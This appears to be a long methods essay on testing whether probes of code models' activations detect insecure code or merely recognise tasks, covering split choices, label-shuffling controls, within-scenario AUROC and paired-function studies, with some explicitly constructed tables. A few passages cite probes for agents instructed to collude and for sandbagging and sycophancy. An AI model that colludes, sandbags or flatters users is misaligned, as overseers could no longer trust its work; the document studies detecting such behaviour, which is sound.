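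In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) applied the same logic to voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. They shuffled the diagnoses among the people and split the recordings at random into training and test sets. The AUROC for the shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95, and the true diagnoses did no better. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the speakers. The effect weakened with more people, so it is probably strongest in datasets with only a few scenarios.

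#### What the control can and cannot show

A high score on random labels shows that a probe could have used the task, but not that the insecurity probe did. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred scenarios if the activations for each scenario are close together, so high scores are expected under a random split.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found such a case in finger-tapping data from 22 people. The classifier could again recognise individuals, but this time it scored higher with the true diagnoses than with nearly all the shuffled ones, so it had also learned something about the disease.

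Critics of control tasks have raised a related objection. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which can only guess on new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes used a language model with random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so it can't measure the probe's capacity alone. This dependence is useful for testing an insecurity probe, because the researcher wants to know how easily this probe can recognise tasks from these activations.

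#### Shuffling the real labels within each scenario

A second control keeps each scenario's vulnerability rate but removes any connection between the labels and the code within each scenario. The researcher shuffles the real labels among the programs of each scenario, separately in the training and test data. In the example, 90 of the 100 upload programs are still labelled vulnerable, but those 90 are chosen at random.

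*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) is a recent precedent. It inserted activations from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and used probes to predict which activations would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have detected only the position. The probes for Llama 3.1 (8B) had a mean AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 when each position had one random label and 0.552 when the real labels were shuffled within each position. Position could therefore explain only a small part of the result.

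Shuffling labels within scenarios instead of positions is likely to give a much higher score. A probe could reach about 0.85 on the four-scenario data under a random split just by learning the scenario rates. The shuffled score therefore serves as a scenario-only baseline that uses the same probe and activations as the real test. Repeating the shuffle many times also gives a p-value, the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Shuffling within each exact prompt instead of each scenario would also rule out differences in wording.

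### Combining the split with the read-out

The choice of split and the choice of read-out test different things, so a full test varies both. It trains one probe at the end of the prompt and another at the code tokens, and scores each under a random split and a scenario-level split. The AUROCs in this table are all constructed, and assume many scenarios with unequal vulnerability rates, for which a scenario-only baseline would score 0.85.

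| What the code-token probe uses | Prompt-end, random | Prompt-end, scenario-level | Code-token, random | Code-token, scenario-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Only the code | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Only general features of the task | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The prompt-end scores are the same in the first three rows because that probe has no code to use, whatever the other probe does.

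A probe that reads only the requested task falls to chance accuracy on new tasks, while a probe that reads only the written code keeps its accuracy. Under a random split, the code-reading probe may even score lower than the prompt-end probe. The most likely way to get a code-reading probe is to train on data with equal numbers of secure and insecure examples in each scenario.

The mixture has the highest score under a random split, but its score falls by 0.22 when the tasks are new. It then scores below the pure code reader because what it learned about the training tasks acts as noise on new ones. A real mixture can keep much more of its score. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* used brain recordings to identify people with depression. The AUROC was 0.9996 under a random split and 0.939 when no person appeared in both training and test. Recognising people was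 enough to explain the first score, because a classifier that had learned only to tell people apart could recover every diagnosis. It could not explain the second score, because the people in the test set were new.

In the last row, the code-token probe and the prompt-end probe both have an AUROC of 0.65 on new tasks, so both may be using something general about the request, such as the programming language. Without the prompt-end probe for comparison, the code-token probe's score would look like modest evidence that it uses the code. Even with a scenario-level split, the code-token probe has to score higher than the prompt-end probe on new tasks to provide that evidence.

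No published insecurity probe appears to have all four scores. Sternfeld and colleagues report the prompt-end score with a random split, although each of their probes covered a single task. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) averages activations over the response tokens and divides the pairs of safe and vulnerable code 80/20 within each weakness type. This gives a code-token score, but the split as described does not keep related tasks together.

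### Wiryadi's test on new weakness types

Wiryadi used the strictest published split for an insecurity probe, holding out both projects and weakness types. The five models, which had 7 to 33 billion parameters, reviewed finished Python functions instead of writing their own.

The training data came from SVEN, a collection of functions from before and after a security fix. Wiryadi used the four weakness types with enough Python examples: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. No project was split between the training and test sets, or between the folds used to choose the layer, pooling and regularisation. All five models ended up with the strongest regularisation Wiryadi tried, so even stronger regularisation might have worked better.

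On 152 functions from held-out projects, the probes had an AUROC of 0.77–0.85 and an accuracy of 72–77%. The same models were 49–52% accurate when asked for a yes or no. For three models, the AUROC was close to the cross-validation score. For Devstral-Small and Llama 3.1, it was lower by 0.075 and 0.059. Some decline is normal because the settings were chosen for having the best cross-validation score.

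Wiryadi then applied the probes, without retraining them, to PatchEval, a set of real disclosed vulnerabilities and their fixes. For 234 of these vulnerabilities, none of the listed weakness types were among the four in training. Wiryadi measured the paired win-rate, the share of cases where the probe scores the vulnerable version higher than its fix (50% by chance).

| Model | AUROC, SVEN, new projects | Win-rate, known types (169) | Win-rate, new types (234) | Win-rate, new types, one function changed (147) |
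|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.846 | 75.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.821 | 79.8% | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.844 | 64.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.771 | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.787 | 66.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |

Wiryadi treats the last column as the main result because a fix to a single function gives the cleanest comparison. The win-rates in that column range from 61% to 67%. Every 95% confidence interval lies above 50%, although the lowest starts at 52.7%.

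The probes also had higher win-rates than the same models' yes-or-no probabilities with each of the three prompts Wiryadi used. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the probes' lead was statistically significant for only one model. The activations may therefore add little to what careful prompting can extract.

#### Why the two measures cannot be subtracted

AUROC compares each vulnerable function with every secure function, most of which perform a different task, whereas the paired win-rate compares it only with its own repaired version. The 24-point gap between an AUROC of 0.85 and a win-rate of 61% therefore doesn't show how much worse the probe does on new weakness types.

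Suppose three vulnerable functions score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and their fixes score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The win-rate is 100%, because each vulnerable function scores higher than its own fix. The AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67, because the function that scored 0.2 is below two of the other fixes and the one that scored 0.6 is below the fix that scored 0.8. The AUROC can also be higher than the win-rate. If two vulnerable functions score 0.4 and 0.9 and their fixes score 0.5 and 0.1, the win-rate is 50% and the AUROC is 0.75.

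Wiryadi's results allow a fairer comparison between the known and new weakness types in PatchEval, because both win-rates include fixes that changed several functions. For the two Qwen models, the win-rate was about 10 points lower on the new types, a little over two standard errors. For the other three models it fell by at most 3 points, and for Llama 3.1 it rose slightly. This is some evidence that the Qwen probes relied on features of the four training types, but there is little evidence that the others did.

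The known and new groups also contain different vulnerabilities, so those in one group may be easier to detect. Wiryadi describes grouping by project only for SVEN. If some SVEN projects also appear in PatchEval, the overlap could have raised either win-rate.

A function and its fix do the same job, so a probe that only recognises the task cannot achieve a win-rate above 50%. The probe might still detect something superficial about fixes, such as an added check. The functions also came without prompts, so the test doesn't measure how well the prompt alone would predict the flaw.

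### When a scenario-level split misleads

#### Too few scenarios

A test set of 1,000 programs sounds large, but if they come from ten scenarios, a probe that recognises only tasks has just ten different scores to give. Its AUROC can then be high or low by luck. For the random-label control with K equally large test scenarios, half of them labelled 1, the standard deviation of a chance-level AUROC is

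√((K + 1) / (3K²))

If all programs in a scenario shared a label, the AUROC of a probe that scored scenarios at random would have a standard deviation of 0.19 for 10 scenarios, 0.11 for the 28 in *BaxBench* and 0.035 for 270, which is about 30% of the tasks in *SPLASH*. With ten scenarios, an AUROC of 0.7 is therefore about one standard deviation above guessing. Real labels vary within each scenario, which narrows the spread, but it is still much wider than it would be if the programs were independent. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole scenarios.

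Having only a few samples per scenario also makes each scenario's AUROC noisy. In a small experiment on collusion, researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 (8B) to tell whether a prompt instructed an agent to collude or to act honestly. Across nine layers, the AUROC was 0.61–0.66 when scenarios could appear in both training and test, and 0.55–0.63 when whole scenarios were held out. But each scenario had only four prompts, so its AUROC could take only five values, and the standard deviation across scenarios was about 0.35. If the 200 prompts covered 50 scenarios, the standard error of the average AUROC is about 0.05, which is as large as most of the drops. The two sets of results are also not strictly comparable, because the first AUROC was pooled over all the prompts and the second was averaged over scenarios.

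#### Scenarios that are nearly the same

A benchmark may count "save an uploaded file" and "store the user's attachment" as separate scenarios. If one is in training and the other in test, the probe can still use the task they share to predict the label. The random-label control would not reveal this, because each scenario gets its own random label.

Fomin's results show how much a probe can benefit from training on a dataset similar to the test set. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin held out one and trained on the other, along with the rest of the collection, the probe detected 71% of these requests on average, compared with 45% when both were held out.

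Datasets of real security fixes can also contain near-copies. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) keeps only one function from each fix, because functions repaired together often share the same flaw and context. For model-written code, a researcher can compute a sentence embedding of each prompt, group very similar prompts, and hold out whole groups. Grouping is especially important in a collection like *SPLASH*, where 819 of the 899 tasks come from one benchmark.

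#### Features that many scenarios share

Different tasks may share a broad feature. For example, saving an upload, displaying a comment and looking up a user all handle input from the web. If such tasks are usually vulnerable and the rest are usually secure, a probe that detects web input will do well on scenarios absent from its training data. Kordonsky and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that links between features and flaws carry over to new types of application.

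To test for this, the researcher can adapt the random-label control by assigning random labels to languages, frameworks or weakness types instead of scenarios, and then splitting by scenario. An average AUROC clearly above 0.5 would show that the probe can recognise that feature in a new task. It wouldn't show whether the insecurity probe uses the feature, so the researcher also needs to test the prompt-end probe and the text baselines on the same scenario-level split.

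Holding out larger groups of scenarios, such as all those with one weakness type or all those that handle web input, is a harder test, but it leaves fewer groups to average over. If all the scenarios come from one benchmark, none of these splits can show how the probe would handle requests written in another style. Fomin similarly warns that held-out datasets built by the same method make a classifier look better than it will be in use.

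#### Flaws that look different in each task

A drop in performance on new scenarios does not prove that a probe was recognising tasks. The model may represent unsafe string concatenation and a missing permission check very differently. A probe could detect the first from the code itself and still fail on the second because its training data had no examples of it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas observed such a drop in probes that could not have used the task as a shortcut, because each was trained on only one of 25 reasoning tasks. For Llama 3.1, the mean AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks that needed the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on tasks that needed a different type. If security flaws vary as much between tasks, a probe that does read the code could lose 0.13 to 0.19 AUROC under a scenario-level split.

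A similar dispute arose in medical research. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that splitting by person is not always a valid substitute for splitting at random, because the training and test data may no longer follow the same distribution. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that classifiers trained on data split by person could miss patterns because they had too little data. They replied that adding data from more people would fix this, and that the shortage could not by itself explain the gap in results between the two splits.

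Balancing secure and insecure code within each prompt makes it harder for the probe to rely on the requested task. If its score still drops on new scenarios, the cause is more likely to be differences between the flaws or too little training data. The researcher can also add training scenarios gradually while keeping the test scenarios fixed. If the score is still rising after all the training scenarios have been added, the probe probably needs a wider variety of them.

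If a company's coding tool handles the same few hundred requests every day, a random split may realistically estimate how often the probe will be right. But the probe still has to outperform a table of past vulnerability rates.

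## Comparing secure and insecure code written for the same task

Within-scenario AUROC compares vulnerable and secure programs only within the same scenario, then averages the results over scenarios. Unlike with pooled AUROC, a probe cannot raise its score by recognising the task.

A probe's AUROC on same-task comparisons can be much lower than its pooled AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines whether a language model's certainty predicts correct answers. On average, 99.05% of the correct–incorrect pairs in its data compare answers to different questions. One measure of certainty had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but 0.583 on pairs that shared a question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a more extreme case in mathematics. A probe on the first four tokens of a model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right with a pooled AUROC of 0.849,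 but its AUROC was 0.496 when Bulut compared attempts at the same problem.

### Computing the estimate

The calculation starts with a probe on the code tokens whose weights, layer and pooling all come from other scenarios.

1. For each held-out scenario, sample many programs from one fixed prompt and label them vulnerable or secure.
2. Drop the programs that do not work, so that the probe cannot score well by detecting broken code.
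3. Keep the scenarios with a minimum number of programs of each class, such as five.
4. In each of these scenarios, compute the share of vulnerable–secure pairs in which the vulnerable program scores higher, counting ties as half.
5. Average the results, giving every scenario equal weight.
6. Draw the same number of scenarios at random with replacement and average again. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

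Steps 4 to 6 take a few lines of Python:

```python
auc = test.groupby("scenario").apply(
    lambda g: roc_auc_score(g["vulnerable"], g["score"]))
estimate = auc.mean()
draws = [auc.sample(frac=1, replace=True).mean() for _ in range(10000)]
low, high = np.percentile(draws, [2.5, 97.5])
```

A scenario's AUROC estimate is unbiased even with only one program of each class, but it is very noisy. With v vulnerable and s secure programs, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of √((v + s + 1) / (12vs)). The table applies this formula to 400 labelled programs.

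| Programs of each class per scenario | Scenarios | Standard deviation in one scenario | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.029 |

The last column hardly changes. But a probe's real performance also varies between scenarios, and only more scenarios can average that out, so many scenarios with few programs each are usually the better choice. Requiring about five programs of each class lets the researcher see roughly where the probe fails.

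The minimum also determines which scenarios are kept, so a study should report how many it dropped. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, computed this kind of AUROC for probes that predict whether model-written code passes its tests. With five attempts at each of 120 tasks, only 19 tasks had both a passing and a failing attempt. With another model and eight attempts at each of 180 tasks, 56 tasks had both.

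#### Weighting the scenarios

Some studies weight each scenario by its number of pairs instead of weighting all scenarios equally. In the four-scenario example, this would give the archive and lookup scenarios 70% of the weight, because their classes are more evenly mixed. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things and can give different results.

The average score depends on how the problems are weighted. Bulut's within-problem figure of 0.496 is an average over 22 problems, weighted by the number of failed attempts at each. Weighting by pairs gives 0.515. In a later check, Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem and found most of the signal in three problems, which had only 84 of the 2,178 failed attempts. If a probe scored 0.85 on those three and 0.5 on the other 19, its average would be 0.55 with equal weights and 0.51 when weighted by failed attempts. A researcher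 should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the score for each scenario.

If there are too few programs per scenario, a researcher can group scenarios with similar vulnerability rates and compare programs within each group. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this with answers to questions, measuring a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it. For an insecurity probe, this is a weaker control than comparing programs within one scenario, because two tasks with the same measured rate may have different true rates, and the probe can use that difference.

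#### Resampling scenarios

Programs from one scenario are not independent evidence about a probe, so the bootstrap has to draw whole scenarios and count a scenario twice if it is drawn twice. Miglani and colleagues disclose that their code merged repeated draws of a scenario into one, and they decline to interpret the resulting intervals. By my calculation, this mistake makes an interval about a quarter too narrow.

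They also disclose that their AUROC code did not average tied ranks and that they chose the best layer using the same scores they reported. Both mistakes are easy to repeat. With fewer than about 20 scenarios, even a correct bootstrap tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

### Why this is the strongest single result

A within-scenario AUROC clearly above 0.5, measured on code tokens from held-out scenarios, rules out more alternative explanations than any other single score. If the secure and insecure programs come from the same prompt, a probe can't tell them apart by recognising the task or the prompt's wording. Features that many tasks share can still raise the pooled AUROC, even on held-out scenarios.

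Even when the task is constant, the probe should be tested on scenarios held out of training. Under a random split, it could rank programs within a familiar task in ways that wouldn't help on a new one. A model often writes the same program more than once, so a test program may be an exact copy of a training program, and the probe could rank it by memorizing the original. The probe could also learn a coincidence, for instance that the variable in the insecure training lookups was usually named `query`.

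Any other difference between the two programs could still explain the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gives an example from reasoning problems, where a probe compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The probe ordered 76% of pairs correctly in the 185 where the incorrect answer committed to a conclusion first, but only 52% in the other 52 pairs. Even with the question held fixed within each pair, the probe may have been responding mainly to when each answer committed to a conclusion.

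The same check works for code. If insecure programs tend to be shorter, a researcher can compute the AUROC separately for pairs in which the insecure program is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A probe that detects the flaw should do about equally well on both groups.

Simple scores computed from the same programs, such as program length or the average log-probability the model gave its own tokens, also make good baselines. Miglani and colleagues' probe for Qwen2.5-Coder had a within-problem AUROC of 0.677, while the log-probability alone reached 0.703. The probe contained information about the individual attempt, but the model's ordinary output gave at least as much.

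### Melo and colleagues' paired C functions

Melo and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of vulnerable and secure code with the same purpose. They used eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and three collections of C code that pair vulnerable versions with fixed ones: DeltaSecommits (1,618 pairs), SVEN (423) and PreciseBugs (4,101).

Probes for the type of weakness had a median AUROC of 0.877, while probes for distinguishing vulnerable from secure code reached at most 0.648. A small neural network did no better at this distinction, at 0.635–0.644. Going by these figures alone, the activations contain a lot of information about what code does but little about whether it is safe.

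Melo and colleagues then compared each vulnerable function with its own fix. They averaged the activations of the vulnerable training functions, subtracted the average for the secure ones, and used the result as a direction:

d = (mean of v − mean of s) / |mean of v − mean of s|

Let v and s be the activations of the vulnerable and secure functions in a test pair. The pair counts as correct if the vulnerable function lies further along the direction d, that is, if (v − s)·d > 0. On DeltaSecommits, accuracy was 87–88% from layer 3 to layer 23 and fell to 70% at layer 27. Averages for groups of models of different sizes and types were between 83% and 86%, and accuracy on SVEN peaked at 86–87%.

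The direction also transferred between kinds of flaw, which would be unexpected if it only recognised one type of weakness. A direction learned from buffer overflows correctly ordered 84% of pairs involving information disclosure and 80% of those involving resource leaks. Transfer was weaker for injection flaws, at 70–75%.

#### How both results can be true

The pairs are ordered well and the classes overlap because unrelated functions differ from each other much more than a function differs from its fix. Suppose that a function's score is the sum of a part it shares with its fix and a part that changes when someone fixes it. A flaw adds 1 to the score on average. The difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.87, and the shared part has a standard deviation of 1.76 across functions. If all of these follow bell curves, the chance that a vulnerable function scores higher than a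 secure one is

Φ(1 / √(2τ² + 0.87²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and τ is the standard deviation of whatever the two functions do not share.

| What the probe compares | τ | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| A function and its own fix | 0 | 87.5% |
| Two programs for the same task | 0.88 (assumed) | 74.5% |
| Two unrelated functions | 1.76 | 64.8% |

I chose the numbers to match the two published results, so the first and last rows are fitted, not predicted. They show that one direction can produce both results. In the last row, the average vulnerable function scores 1 and the average secure function scores 0, but each class has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Around 30% of secure functions therefore score above the average vulnerable one, and the best single threshold is right only 61% of the time.

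The middle row is a guess at where model-written code might fall. Two programs written for the same prompt usually differ more than a function and its fixed version, but less than two unrelated functions. A within-scenario AUROC is therefore not directly comparable with either published figure.

Melo and colleagues conclude that models encode vulnerability as a relation between two versions of code, one riskier than the other. This conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers ran each function through the model separately and made the comparison themselves by subtracting one activation from the other, which removed most of what the functions had in common. A weak signal in each activation, hidden by large differences between functions, would give the same results.

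The two measurements also differ in method. The paired result comes from raw activations, while the AUROC of 0.648 comes from logistic regression on the 50 directions in which activations varied most. Those 50 directions keep only 61% of the variation, so they could miss a small difference between a function and its fix. But using 100 directions changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, so the lost variation probably explains little of the gap.

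Melo and colleagues report that keeping both members of a pair in the same fold, instead of ignoring the pairing, raised AUROC by 0.055 with last-token activations and by 0.016 with averaged ones. This is probably because a test function's near-copy would otherwise appear in training with the opposite label, which pushes the prediction the wrong way.

#### Does length explain the pairs?

Vulnerable functions in DeltaSecommits are 20% longer on average than secure ones, so the direction might measure length. However, removing the effect of length left the AUROC of the vulnerable-against-secure probes essentially unchanged.

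This control is convincing for the AUROC but provides little evidence about the 87–88% success on pairs. Suppose that every vulnerable function is exactly 20% longer than its fix, and that function lengths vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. Length alone would then order 100% of the pairs correctly, but its AUROC would be only 0.55, because a 20% difference is tiny compared with the differences between functions. Removing length would therefore barely affect the AUROC, but it could remove most of the success on pairs.

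Melo and colleagues describe recomputing the direction after removing the effect of length, but they give no paired result for it. Their method may also be flawed. They predict activations from length separately for vulnerable and secure functions, then subtract the predictions from the activations. If each regression has its own intercept, the subtraction also removes the average difference between the classes, which defines the direction.

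A simpler control would be to count how many pairs length alone orders correctly. Another would be to test the direction only on pairs in which the fixed version is at least as long as the vulnerable one. If the direction still ordered about 87% of those pairs correctly, length could not explain the result.

### How unrelated code flatters a detector

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varied the secure examples while using the same pool of vulnerable ones. Its detectors are fine-tuned classifiers, not probes. They were fine-tuned with LoRA, which modifies the model by adding a small number of trainable weights, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. The experiment therefore shows what a detector learns from each kind of data, not what an unmodified model's activations contain.

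The data came from three collections of C and C++ functions taken from real security fixes. Two datasets shared the same 24,747 vulnerable functions; one added 19,418 patched versions, and the other added 19,418 unrelated normal functions. Huang and colleagues trained five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on both. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, trained to answer without written reasoning. I calculated balanced accuracy from the published rates as the average of the accuracy on vulnerable functions and the accuracy on the others.

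| Secure code in training | Secure code in test | Flaws found | False-positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | unrelated | 84.4% | 22.8% | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| unrelated | patched | 97.5% | 94.4% | 72.7% | 51.5% |
| patched | patched | 72.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% | 55.0% |
| patched | unrelated | 77.1% | 74.9% | 65.9% | 51.1% |

The detector that appeared to perform well against unrelated code flagged 94% of patched functions as vulnerable. The other four models showed the same pattern, with false-positive rates of 94–95% on patched functions and 22–30% on unrelated code. This failure is not visible in the F1 score, because calling every function vulnerable would also give an F1 of about 73% in this test.

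The figure of 94% may exaggerate the problem. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so changing the secure ones should hardly affect the share of flaws found, yet that share rose from 84% to 97%. One explanation is that Huang and colleagues split the two datasets separately. Many vulnerable functions in the paired test would then have been in the unpaired training data, and the detector may have flagged their patches because it had memorized nearly identical code. The third row avoids this overlap because its split keeps each function and its patch on the same side. Balanced accuracy in that row is 55%, which is still close to chance.

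Training the models to write out their reasoning lowered the false-positive rate on patches from 94% to 60% for the Qwen3-8B detector trained on unrelated code. Huang and colleagues treat this as a partial remedy, but the share of flaws found also fell, from 97% to 63%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, at 51.9%, so the detector flagged less code but was little better at telling flawed code from patched code.

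Patch size also mattered. In a further test on complete pairs, Qwen3-8B without reasoning was 54% accurate when the two versions were nearly identical and 64% accurate when they differed most. The correlation across individual samples was weak, and Huang and colleagues point out that small changes are harder for anyone to judge. A study that reports how well a probe orders pairs should still report patch size, since differences in patch size alone may explain why two studies get different results.

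The same shortcut is open to an insecurity probe trained on vulnerable code for some tasks and secure code for others.

### What patches change besides the flaw

A function and its patched version serve the same purpose, but they differ in more than security. The patched version is often longer or has an added bounds check, a call to a sanitising function or an error message. A probe that detects extra checks would order many pairs correctly even if it cannot distinguish checks that work from checks that don't. Wiryadi's paired win-rate, described earlier, has the same limitation.

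In the `find_user` example, a patch might stop the attack by rejecting names that contain anything but letters. A decoy patch might add a check that rejects only empty names, leaving the concatenation unchanged and the attack possible. If the probe's score falls equally for both patches, the probe is detecting the added check rather than the security of the code.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may represent code changes in general. Ruling this out would require pairs of code samples from before and after ordinary maintenance, such as refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. They found few such pairs for C, and the C++ refactoring dataset they cite has only 16 examples.

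Miglani and colleagues separated an edit from its effect in another way. They made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared edits that broke the program with edits of the same kind that did not. Although both groups of programs had been edited, their probe for the model DiffuCoder reached AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two sets of these programs. For security, a researcher could compare edits to a secure program that open a vulnerability with edits of the same kind that do not.

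Wrong labels limit how much can be learned from pairs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that labels in their three source collections are more than 50% accurate, which still leaves room for many errors. If only 60% of pairs contained a real flaw and its fix, a perfect security detector would order those correctly and get about half of the rest right by chance, for a total of 80%. A higher score on such data would have to come from something other than security.

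Pairs from repositories also consist mostly of human-written code. The fixed version usually stays in the project, so a model may have seen it more often in training than the vulnerable one, and a probe might detect that familiarity rather than the vulnerability. Even a result free of such confounds would not show that the probe works on programs the model writes itself, which may differ in style and contain different mistakes.

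### Sampling both versions from one prompt

Sampling a model repeatedly on the same prompt, at a temperature above zero, can produce both secure and vulnerable programs. Comparing these programs keeps the model and the instructions constant. Sternfeld and colleagues used temperature 0 for their main experiments, so they had to compare programs from slightly different prompts.

The number of samples needed depends on how often the model writes the flaw. For a prompt with a vulnerability rate of 30%, 30 working programs have a 97% chance of including at least five secure and five insecure ones. At a rate of 10%, that chance is 18%, and it takes 100 programs to raise it to 98%. At 5%, even 100 programs give only a 56% chance. Duplicate programs add little evidence, so a study should also report how many distinct programs it has.

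These samples still differ in more than security. For example, one program may use another library or put the query in a helper function. The researcher did not choose these differences, and no developer introduced them while fixing a flaw, so across many scenarios they should be less consistent than the habits of people who write patches. The researcher can test any that remain consistent in the same way as length.

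#### When the label reveals the author

In *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) show why both classes should come from the same model. They looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect code in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They put a task and a solution into a prompt and recorded the activation at the last token. For each task, they subtracted the incorrect solution's activation from the correct solution's. They took the main pattern of variation in these differences as the direction.

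In the main experiment, the correct and incorrect solutions to the same task came from different sources. Each correct solution was the benchmark's reference solution, and the incorrect ones were failed attempts by other language models. For the benchmark BigCodeBench, those models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A direction that distinguished reference solutions from model-written code would therefore have identified the correct solution every time.

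The reference solutions seem to have been easy to recognise. The four models assigned the highest probability to the reference only 5–6% of the time, whereas random choice picked it 27.5% of the time. Reference code was evidently less predictable to the models than the failed attempts, regardless of its correctness.

In a second experiment, each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 1.0, and these were ranked using the direction, so the programs being compared no longer differed in authorship. The table compares the two experiments on BigCodeBench, using directions learned from that benchmark's reference solutions and failed attempts.

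| Model | Reference solution chosen from four | Own top-ranked program correct | Own randomly chosen program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.1% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen | 54.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama | 50.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenCoder | 56.3% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

Directions that found the reference solution about half the time did no better than chance at choosing among the model's own programs. Three stronger models had failed these tasks, so few programs were correct, and one percentage point is fewer than four tasks. The small shortfalls could therefore be luck, but the large advantage from the first experiment disappeared. On HumanEval, an easier benchmark, the direction learned on HumanEval raised Qwen's success rate from 64.5% to 85.1%, made no difference for CodeLlama, and lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9% to 63.6%.

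Ribeiro and colleagues also learned directions from a small synthetic set in which one model had written both the correct and the incorrect solutions. These directions beat random choice in six of eight comparisons, while directions learned from each benchmark's own reference solutions did so in two of eight. One would expect this difference if authorship had contaminated the reference-based directions, although few of the individual differences were statistically significant. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the different sources of the solutions may partly explain why the two experiments disagree.

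An insecurity dataset would have the same problem if its secure programs came from human fixes or a stronger model and its vulnerable ones came from the model under study. The probe could learn to recognise who wrote the code, even if every pair shared a task and a task-only predictor scored exactly 0.5.

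## Removing, swapping or erasing the task information

A researcher can also test a trained probe by keeping its weights fixed and changing its input. If the score moves when only the task information changes, the probe depends on that information. Changing only the task information is hard, because deleting or swapping text gives the model input it would rarely see, and erasing the task from the activations can also erase evidence of the flaw.

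### Removing the prompt

The simplest test is to run the model on the finished code without the request and apply the probe at the same code tokens. These tokens can no longer attend to the request, so nothing in their activations comes from it.

Testing a probe by removing the prompts requires programs for many tasks, with flaws at their natural rates. Suppose that removing the prompts lowers the probe's pooled AUROC from 0.88 to 0.75 but leaves its AUROC within prompts at 0.70. The probe still ranks programs for the same request as well as before, so it probably lost a way of telling requests apart. If the AUROC within prompts also fell, task recognition could not explain that drop, because the compared programs shared a request. The model may have needed the request to interpret the code, or the bare code may have produced activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

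An unchanged score shows that the probe does not need the request, but the probe may still be relying on information about the task that the code reveals.

The researcher can check whether the missing text itself matters by substituting a neutral request of similar length, such as "Write the next function in this file". The average score is also worth reporting, because an equal shift in every program's score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can push most programs over an alarm threshold.

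The closest published example involving a vulnerability probe is in *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026). The probe scores C and C++ functions that a model reads together with security context, such as a description of the module's likely attackers, warnings from a static analyser and related code from the same file. Removing this context lowered validation accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With the same model, the full system was 58.9% accurate on the test set, so 1.9 points could still be a sizeable part of its improvement over guessing.

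This result is only weak evidence about whether the probe reads the requested task. Lbath and Amini removed background information, not a request to write code, and they do not say whether they retrained the probe without it. Their data also pair each vulnerable function with a benign version of the same function, so a probe that recognised only the function's purpose would score about 50% with or without the context.

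#### Deleting text and ignoring it

To remove the prompt's influence on the pooled score, the researcher has to delete the prompt text and run the model again. Leaving the prompt's tokens out of the pooling is not enough, because the code tokens have already attended to them.

Text that reveals the answer can account for much of a probe's performance. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. A system prompt or the model's written reasoning can reveal the behaviour these probes are supposed to detect. When the researchers filtered out the tokens containing such evidence, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They note that this kind of filtering is already standard practice in evaluating monitors of a model's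 output.

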